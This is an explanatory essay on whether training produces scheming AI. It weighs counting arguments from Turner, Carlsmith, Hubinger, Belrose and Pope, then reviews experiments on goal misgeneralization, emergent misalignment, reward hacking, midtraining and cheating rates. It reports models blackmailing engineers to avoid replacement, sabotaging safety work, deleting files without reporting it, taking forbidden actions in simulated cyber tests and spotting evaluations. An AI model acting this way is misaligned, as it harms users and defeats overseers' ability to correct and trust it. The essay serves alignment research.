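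Turner, whose power-seeking theorems also count reward functions, made a similar case in a memo inspired by a draft of their essay. Turner is more specific about the error, saying that both arguments count functions when they should count the weight settings that produce them. Fixing the argument for scheming would require estimating how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than listing goals. Turner concludes that the existing counting arguments provide practically no evidence that ordinary language-model training produces schemers. The conclusion doesn't cover systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, which Turner does worry about.

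The parallel convincingly refutes the strict argument. In both cases, many hypotheses fit the training data equally well, so inductive bias determines which one training selects, and counting the bad ones reveals nothing about that bias. In the case we can check, the bias favoured the rare, useful hypotheses by an astronomical margin.

But training the network on all 100 million sums would rule out every function that gets any of them wrong, while training it on every task the developers could think of might not rule out any schemers. A schemer can also do excellently on new data in arithmetic, chemistry and everything else its trainers test, so the fact that networks generalise well doesn't directly show that they don't scheme.

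### What Carlsmith and others replied

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but didn't think that a mistaken forecast about overfitting discredits the hazy argument. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, and counting cuisines gives 33%. Either way, it would be strange to rule out Chinese food.

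Suppose the town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and you learn that Bob went golfing last week. Counting venues would have led you to expect a cinema trip, but you can't infer much about his dinner from that mistake. Carlsmith thinks that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had run the experiments, and that the same is true of scheming now.

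Carlsmith also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If you know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, you will probably give each resident about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to make those chances equal. Belrose and Pope show that such reasoning can go badly wrong, but they don't offer another way to set probabilities in cases like this.

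Evidence about the biases of gradient descent would settle more than this debate about ignorance can. Carlsmith thinks active evidence that these biases disfavour schemers could make scheming very unlikely, whatever one thinks of counting. That evidence would have to identify a property that training favours and schemers lack. Behaving the same on new data isn't enough, because a schemer can pursue one goal consistently in training and afterwards. Simplicity is a better candidate, but some people think it favours schemers.

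Another commenter objected that networks generalise well today only because people worked hard on it. The commenter argued that early attempts at training probably failed in many ways, and that nobody has yet done the equivalent work to prevent scheming. The objection is only partly right about overfitting. Engineers did spend decades keeping the designs that worked, but Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised without the standard protections against overfitting.

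They could do this because overfitting is easy to detect. Anyone can set aside some data, test the network on it and try another design if the result is poor. A good schemer would pass that kind of test, so developers can't select against scheming in the same way unless they can detect it. This objection is therefore stronger as a warning about feedback than as an explanation of why networks generalise.

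### What should the count run over?

Hubinger replied that the parallel argument fails because it counts functions when it should count weight settings or computer programs. Many different programs can draw the same straight line, since one can add comments or other useless text to the shortest of them. Suppose programs are *n* bits long and a rule fixes *k* of those bits. The rest can be anything, so 2^(*n*−*k*) programs implement the rule, or one program in 2^*k*. A simple rule fixes fewer bits, so far more programs implement it than implement a complicated rule. This count correctly predicts that a learner will generalise when the truth is simple.

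Hubinger thinks this kind of count still favours schemers. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes illustrates why by comparing the strings "The goal is helpfulness" and "The goal is". The second uses fewer characters and leaves the rest of the memory free to contain any goal. If every possible goal would lead a capable model to give the right answers in training, the shorter string fits just as well and has many more completions. Byrnes adds that this assumes a model already capable of scheming, and that the count provides negligible evidence if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

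Turner was unconvinced. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make the argument rigorously, so Turner doubted that the argument could ever have been about weight settings. A count over abstract programs is well defined, but Turner thought it had even less to do with neural networks than a count over functions. Hubinger claimed only that the mathematics prevents mistakes in applying a count, not that it provides strong evidence for scheming.

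Part of this dispute is about what to call a counting argument. Belrose was willing to use the actual distribution from which a network's starting weights are drawn, but wouldn't call the result a counting argument because it doesn't rely on indifference. Another commenter asked what counting adds once we have weighted the possibilities. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, we can be confident that its chance of heads is about 60%, even though almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong.

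A defender of the counting argument answered that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable weighting proposed so far. The reply was that the same argument would seem to rule out image recognition and helpful chatbots, which also require networks to generalise as people intend.

A similar exchange took place on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, when a post applied Bertrand's paradox to AI goals. Its author compared a list of possible goals to a map projection. Some maps make Greenland look almost as big as Africa, and a simple list could likewise make harmful goals look more common than they are, because it distorts the space of complicated systems that would have those goals. One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description of the space. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered that hardly any of the possible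 sets of DNA for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but natural selection produced legs anyway.

The reader then gave some numbers, which they admitted were invented. They put the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly at almost zero if it is chosen at random, perhaps 20% if it starts from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. An estimate made this way depends almost entirely on beliefs about training, rather than on the original count.

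These are mostly disagreements about probability. Two people could know the same facts about networks and still disagree about how to divide their belief among possibilities they can't tell apart, or whether 1,000 unknown restaurants should count for more than one. Experiments won't settle that, but they could in principle settle how much of parameter space schemers occupy and whether training finds them in proportion to that share.

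### Is there a goal to count?

Counting goals makes most sense if someone could replace a model's goal without changing the rest of the model. Belrose and Pope call the idea that models have such a goal "goal realism", and picture it as a "goal slot" attached to an all-purpose engine for achieving whatever is in the slot. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If goals explain behaviour, this rule would allow a count of goals but not a count of behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold.

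Belrose and Pope think that behaviour comes before goals. In their view, a network learns many habits that apply in different situations, and people describe some of the resulting patterns as goals. They think a separate mechanism that could serve any goal would be wasteful, because it would have to keep information that the current task doesn't need.

Even an explicit internal objective might not produce a schemer. In one of their examples, a hospital's program generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the program considers more and more plans, it will find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room for ever and never operate. It won't start blackmailing the hospital's managers. Searching hard for a high score therefore need not produce the coherent ambition that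 scheming requires. The search can still be dangerous, since a patient who needs the operation could die.

Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. People buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there and can see how the ticket will help. If a model plans in that way, it has goals in the sense that matters, whatever they are made of. Belrose later explained that the essay didn't deny that some AIs will have goals in an ordinary sense, and that its section on goal realism was a second argument for readers who still accepted some form of indifference.

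*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes researchers who attribute goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour from those who look for a goal among its internal states. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, there may be no definite set of goals to count. But two models could still behave identically in training and differently when they get a chance to seize power, whether or not anyone calls the difference a goal. Describing the risk this way avoids the question of whether models have definite goals, but it turns the argument into a count of behaviours, the same kind of count that wrongly predicts overfitting.

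### Simple goals and extra reasoning

Schemers may have an advantage because they can be simpler. Hubinger treats a model as a picture of the world, a procedure for making plans and a goal. All models that do well need roughly the same picture and procedure, so they differ mainly in the goal. A well-meaning model's goal has to match everything the trainers want, while a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal.

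Carlsmith thinks this advantage is small because every capable model will already understand what the trainers want. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts and any of them could become its goal. A 50-bit label is enough to identify any one of them, so aiming the model at the intended concept instead of the simplest one might take about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

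The schemer's extra reasoning seems to use a larger share of a network's computation than the share of parameters its simpler goal saves. If a network can perform 10,000 steps in a row and needs ten of them to work out that it should please its trainers, scheming uses 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty, even from scratch, would take at most 0.0001% of a model's parameters. He therefore guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity, although a model that could remember its decision to scheme wouldn't have to repeat this reasoning every time.

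Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on how the simplicity bias works. It is a negligible share of the network's capacity. But if training favours goals in proportion to 2^−length, as in a count over programs, a 50-bit difference gives the simplest goal an advantage of 2^50, or about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith's calculation applies if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work, and Hubinger's applies if training resembles a random draw from short programs. This disagreement is about how networks learn, so taking a different view of indifference wouldn't resolve it.

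Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that developers can exploit this. Larger models do better partly because they have enough computation to run simpler but slower procedures. In one experiment on translation, the smallest networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data, which Hubinger takes as evidence that forcing models to use less computation makes them generalise badly. Carlsmith reports Rohin Shah's objection that current large models don't fit their training data perfectly, so the comparison may not apply to them.

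Training may also not be sensitive enough for either effect to matter. A 0.1% difference in computation could easily matter less than when developers happen to stop training or how much room they give the model to write out its reasoning.

Belrose and Pope made another argument by parody, this time about simplicity. In the parody, a bias towards simplicity should produce overfitting, because an overfitted network could give the same answer to every input outside its training data, which is very simple. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function isn't simple at all. This seems right, because the network would have to distinguish its training inputs from all others.

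Belrose and Pope make a better point when they note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. This counts against scheming, but it is unclear how much, because language models also learn that a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

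### The path of training

The order in which a model learns things may matter more than which final model is simplest. Hubinger considers a model that first learns a rough idea of gold coins and then comes to understand what its trainers want. Its understanding is now more accurate than its goal, so training can improve its performance by connecting the two in one of several ways.

Training could refine the model's idea of a coin until it is perfect, but each refinement brings a smaller improvement than the last. It could instead make the model aim at whatever the trainers want, but the model might slightly mistake what that is. Or it could extend the model's goal from getting coins now to getting coins forever. The model can then work out for itself that it should please the trainers, and do so as well as its understanding allows. Hubinger considers this the shortest of the three paths.

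Another version of the counting argument is that if goals that lead to scheming are common, one of them is probably close to whatever goal the model already has. Carlsmith finds this worrying, but doubts that training can easily reach such a goal. Gradient descent makes small changes, and a slightly longer-term goal won't necessarily earn more reward than the old one. Early training should also have brought the model close to the behaviour its trainers want. If its motives are a messy set of habits focused on the current task, redirecting them to the distant future could take more work than correcting them.

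*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that pre-training on human text teaches models human concepts early, which is another reason to doubt the path Hubinger describes. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton expects developers to keep starting with this kind of pre-training and then to train models to follow directions within ethical limits. Wheaton names four properties a model would need before it could scheme, beginning with goal-directed behaviour, and puts the chance of scheming by default below 1%.

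That is at least 25 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the model has coherent goals and understands its situation, while Wheaton's includes the chance that the model never becomes goal-directed. Some of the gap comes from this difference, and some from different expectations about the order in which models learn.

### Selecting motives by what they do

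Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe which motives training strengthens instead of counting goals. In their model, an AI's behaviour comes from patterns of thought active in different contexts. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and loses influence otherwise.

A schemer fits this description because it behaves well to preserve its influence. A model that simply wants reward also fits, as does one with a mix of motives that happen to work well together in training. Selection by behaviour can rule out motives that lead to poor performance, but it can't distinguish between motives that perform equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore still need assumptions about which of these motives are likely to arise, much as the Bayesian version of the counting argument needs an inductive bias.

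Their model does make the comparison fairer, because it includes strong alternatives to scheming that aren't well-meaning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A model with this goal can pursue reward directly, so it may be nearly as simple as a schemer and also faster. If so, an argument that training won't produce a model with exactly the intended goal doesn't establish that it will produce a schemer. A reward-seeker could still cheat or deceive, but it may have no plans beyond the current task.

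A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay suggested a route to scheming that also doesn't depend on counting. If human raters make systematic mistakes, training could directly reward a model for deceiving them, and developers might not notice. Belrose replied that the suggestion needed a concrete proposal, and expected future AIs to be much better aligned than humans because people will have far more control over them. The commenter's worry deserves some weight because training selects by behaviour, so a pattern of thought that leads to successful deception will gain influence if the raters reward the result.

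*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, stresses that motives matter because AIs with identical behaviour in training can produce radically different results in deployment. It also acknowledges an important omission in the behavioral selection model, which doesn't describe how a capable AI might think about its own motives and revise them.

A commenter on *The behavioral selection model* asked what happens to the distinction between training and use if an AI keeps learning after release. Mistakes that people notice could then become training examples. This would weaken a schemer that took small opportunities and got caught, but not one that waited for an opportunity large enough to end its training.

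## Which goals trained models have in fact acquired

Researchers have trained many systems on data that fit several goals equally well, then put them in situations where those goals lead to different behaviour. The results can test counting arguments about goals, much as the dates of computer victories tested arguments from the size of a game.

If training amounted to a random draw from all the goals that fit the data, the resulting goal would be hard to predict and would vary between runs. A few corrective examples would hardly help, because an enormous number of wrong goals would fit those too. If inductive bias determines the goal, as critics of counting arguments hold, mistakes should be repeatable and traceable to the training data. Mistakes alone don't favour either side. Harms, for example, expects an AI trained to paint a barn red to acquire goals based on things that merely accompanied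 red barns in training, which could happen without a random draw.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the network still played skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

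The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same score in every training level, and the network learned to go right. Repeated training runs from different random starting points consistently produced the same result.

The coin had also always been next to a wall, so the network might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The player reached it 114 times, and passed through and kept going right every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses the player's actions.

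Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the network's behaviour, and more variation helped further. The effect of so few levels is surprising because an agent running right often hits a moved coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the original experiment, and its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. At about that rate, an agent that always ran right would miss the coin in fewer than half of the altered levels, and so in less than 1% of all training levels. That small loss of reward was enough to change what the network went for.

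A count of rules would have predicted a much worse result. In each of 1,000 new levels with moved coins, a rule that fits the training data could send the player either to the coin or to the right, which makes 2^1,000 combinations. In nearly all of them, the player goes for the coin in only about half of the levels. Training moved the network towards the one simple rule that covers every level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that less varied training could also be enough. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

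Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner instead. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape like the network in Hubinger's example.

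Some wrong goals are easier to learn because pursuing them leads to reward more often. In a game where each chest needs a key, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, and trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

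These mistakes were simple, repeatable and close to the intended goal, as one would expect from inductive bias. They also confirm the more modest claim that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal. The 2% remedy worked because the researchers knew which two goals to separate, but nobody has a complete list of the goals that would produce the same behavior in training for a system trained on millions of varied tasks.

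### From insecure code to bad advice

Language models start with far more concepts than game-playing networks, so their training could strengthen many more goals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

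At least two rules fit this training data. One is to write insecure code when someone asks for code and otherwise behave as before. The other is to be harmful in general. Nothing in the training data required the second rule, but the model moved towards it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

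In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of answers made the model broadly misaligned. Correct answers to the same questions did not, so the misalignment was caused by the content of the answers and not the extra training.

They also tested whether training on incorrect advice simply undid the model's safety training. Before the experiment, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training scored 7% on their misalignment test, because it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas. Training on incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

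In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, without giving it any bad answers to copy. It also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. An existing representation would also let a short instruction replace a complete description of human values, but here it would have made a bad goal easier to learn.

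The trained models gave mostly coherent answers to other questions, in a character familiar from human writing. We could not have predicted this by counting functions, because almost all the functions that fit 6,000 coding answers would produce gibberish in reply to any other question.

### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

In a follow-up, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared broad misalignment with misalignment confined to the training task, and argued that the broad kind is easier to induce. This conflicts with the intuition that a model should change no more than its new data require. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong training run that fitted the data at least as well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. The broad solution may take up more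 parameter volume, but failing to find the narrow one doesn't establish that.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas, the characters that a model learns from human text. They broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models trained to give bad answers.

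Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training data, using the model's internal representations from before that training. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the trained model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts.

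Misalignment depended on the form of the training data as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. This counts against a single "evil" direction shared by all such models, although models trained on similarly worded data did have similar directions.

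The two explanations propose different mechanisms, but in both the result depends on what the model had learned before the harmful training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with small models and artificial data. For a harder task, how far misbehaviour spread depended on how much of the misaligned variant the model had seen in pretraining. A count of the goals that fit the final training data does not account for this earlier learning.

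### How durable is the change?

Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Correcting the model should have been harder than that if it had acquired a random wrong goal.

Later work makes the correction look less complete. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first also found that a few good examples reversed the damage almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour, so some of the published results may reflect superficial features of the data.

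Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding data. Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from models trained on these mixtures. The coding-style prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

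| Model | Insecure code in the data | Ordinary prompt | Coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip.

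The models had learned to misbehave broadly, but only in contexts that resembled the bad examples. Neither of the two rules that seemed to fit the insecure code describes this behavior. The trigger is a surface feature of the training data, and there is no sign that the model was waiting for an opportunity, so the behavior resembles scheming only in that the model behaves well in one setting and badly in another. It shows that a model can pass a test made of standard questions and still have a large problem.

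### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, arises in ordinary training, whereas insecure code and poisoned recipes are artificial data. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), the other misbehaviour appeared at about the same point in training as the cheating and included attempts to sabotage safety work.

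According to the summary of the study in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard alignment training made the model behave safely in chat-like conversations but left it misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent.

Two other measures worked better. Training the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated the spread. The other measure was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed on these tasks. The model can still learn to cheat, but training does less to link cheating with being a bad assistant.

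The same cheating earned the same reward with or without these measures, but it led to different behaviour elsewhere because the model interpreted the cheating differently. This poses a difficulty for any argument that counts the goals compatible with a reward.

Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation on three harmful datasets. It prevented misalignment on standard questions, but prompts worded like the inoculation could still trigger misalignment, even when they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, as it probably would in the reinforcement learning that companies use.

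Wang and colleagues trained a model in which reward hacking occurred on real coding tasks, and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat later misbehaved more seriously.

### Same examples, different values

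A clean test of what determines which goal a model learns keeps the final training examples fixed and varies the text the model was trained on beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model to express the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese.

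Before this fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese examples were identical, so the difference came from the documents. Training on these documents is called midtraining because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning.

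The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. In 2025 Anthropic had tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, as *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In the version used for the midtraining experiment, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do something harmful to prevent this. Midtraining on documents about the intended principles, followed by training on ordinary conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written reasoning, without the documents, cut it only to 48% and 14%. With much more conversation data, this simpler method matched midtraining in one of the two models.

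Training text about AI in general can also affect how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They asked the models to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of imagined situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The added documents about AI were based on the "familiar" questions but not on the "new" ones.

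| Text about AI in pretraining | Familiar questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the text. After all the models received the same further training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given the positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model given ordinary text. The model that had read more about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the one given ordinary text, which we wouldn't expect if models simply copied what they read.

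In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI couldn't reproduce the benefit in more realistic conditions. It midtrained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, either positive or negative, then used reinforcement learning to train them on mathematics and programming. The two versions still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions like those in the original study. They showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations, and their average scores on agent tasks were about the same as those of a model not trained on the documents.

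The cheese experiment shows that the text a model is trained on earlier can determine which goal it learns, but OpenAI's result shows that it may not once the model has gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested one kind of document on one model, and suggests that a different mixture, more text or starting earlier might work better.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to adopt a character, described in a written constitution, that avoids gambling with resources. They chose this trait because a misaligned but cautious AI might prefer making a deal with people to rebelling. The models had never seen the test format, yet they did about as well as models trained on it directly, and two of the four generalized better to unfamiliar choices.

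Character training can also have side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three kinds of constitution. None of the versions showed flagrant emergent misalignment, but between 15.0% and 40.5% of their answers were subtly misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Some of the flagged answers were merely politically sensitive, so these figures probably overstate the harm.

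### Cheating rates in current models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often current models cheat. Its test gives a model ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that InternetUA reports.

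| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The space of possible goals is the same for every model in the table, so its size can't explain why one cheats almost 80 times as often as another. The theorem that nearly every imperfect reward is hackable can't explain it either, because it applies equally to all of them. The differences must come from how developers built and trained the models. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so one company's methods can give very different results.

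The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between how capable models were and how often they tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. More capable models might cheat less because they can do the work honestly, or more because they find more loopholes. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the institute thinks the details of training substantially shape how often.

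Every model cheated, which gives the pessimists some support, since developers presumably didn't want any of them to. But cheating is a specific kind of failure that training can directly reward whenever a scoring system has a flaw, so it is weak evidence that training produces arbitrary goals.

### What behaviour can't settle

A model's cheating rate also depends on the situation it is in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had no record of others' work, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, though the models' weights were the same. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

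These agents' actions are consistent with wanting to pass the test, copying their colleagues, or having concluded that cheating was allowed, much as running right was consistent with seeking either the coin or the wall. AISI doesn't take cheating to imply an intention to deceive. When it asked models about their actions, they called them wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so it can't reliably show which description is right either.

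The measurements also have errors. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts of cheating reflect what its detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model. Li and colleagues scored harmfulness with a language model, whose scores correlated with those of human judges at only about 0.6.

Good behaviour on one test may not carry over to another. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view in its title, but even if that view is right, a model that seldom cheats on office tasks could still take serious unauthorised actions elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took forbidden actions in simulated cyber tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

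Models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI points out that training on documents about AI safety could improve a model's scores by making it better at spotting evaluations, without improving its behaviour in real use. If so, some of the improvement from midtraining may not be real, and further tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal that.

The argument for scheming predicts that a scheming model will behave well on every test it recognises, so a low cheating rate barely changes the odds between a well-meaning model and a patient schemer, though it is evidence against careless reward-seeking. Most of the failures in this section came from systems that made no attempt to hide them. These failures show that training often favours goals that are simple, familiar or directly rewarded, but a long-term hidden goal could in principle be simple too.

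Later models may acquire goals differently. The CoinRun agent couldn't think about its own training, and the language models in most of these experiments had learned from a fixed set of examples. A model that understands how people train it, keeps learning after release and reasons about which goals to keep could develop its goals in a way that none of these experiments tested.
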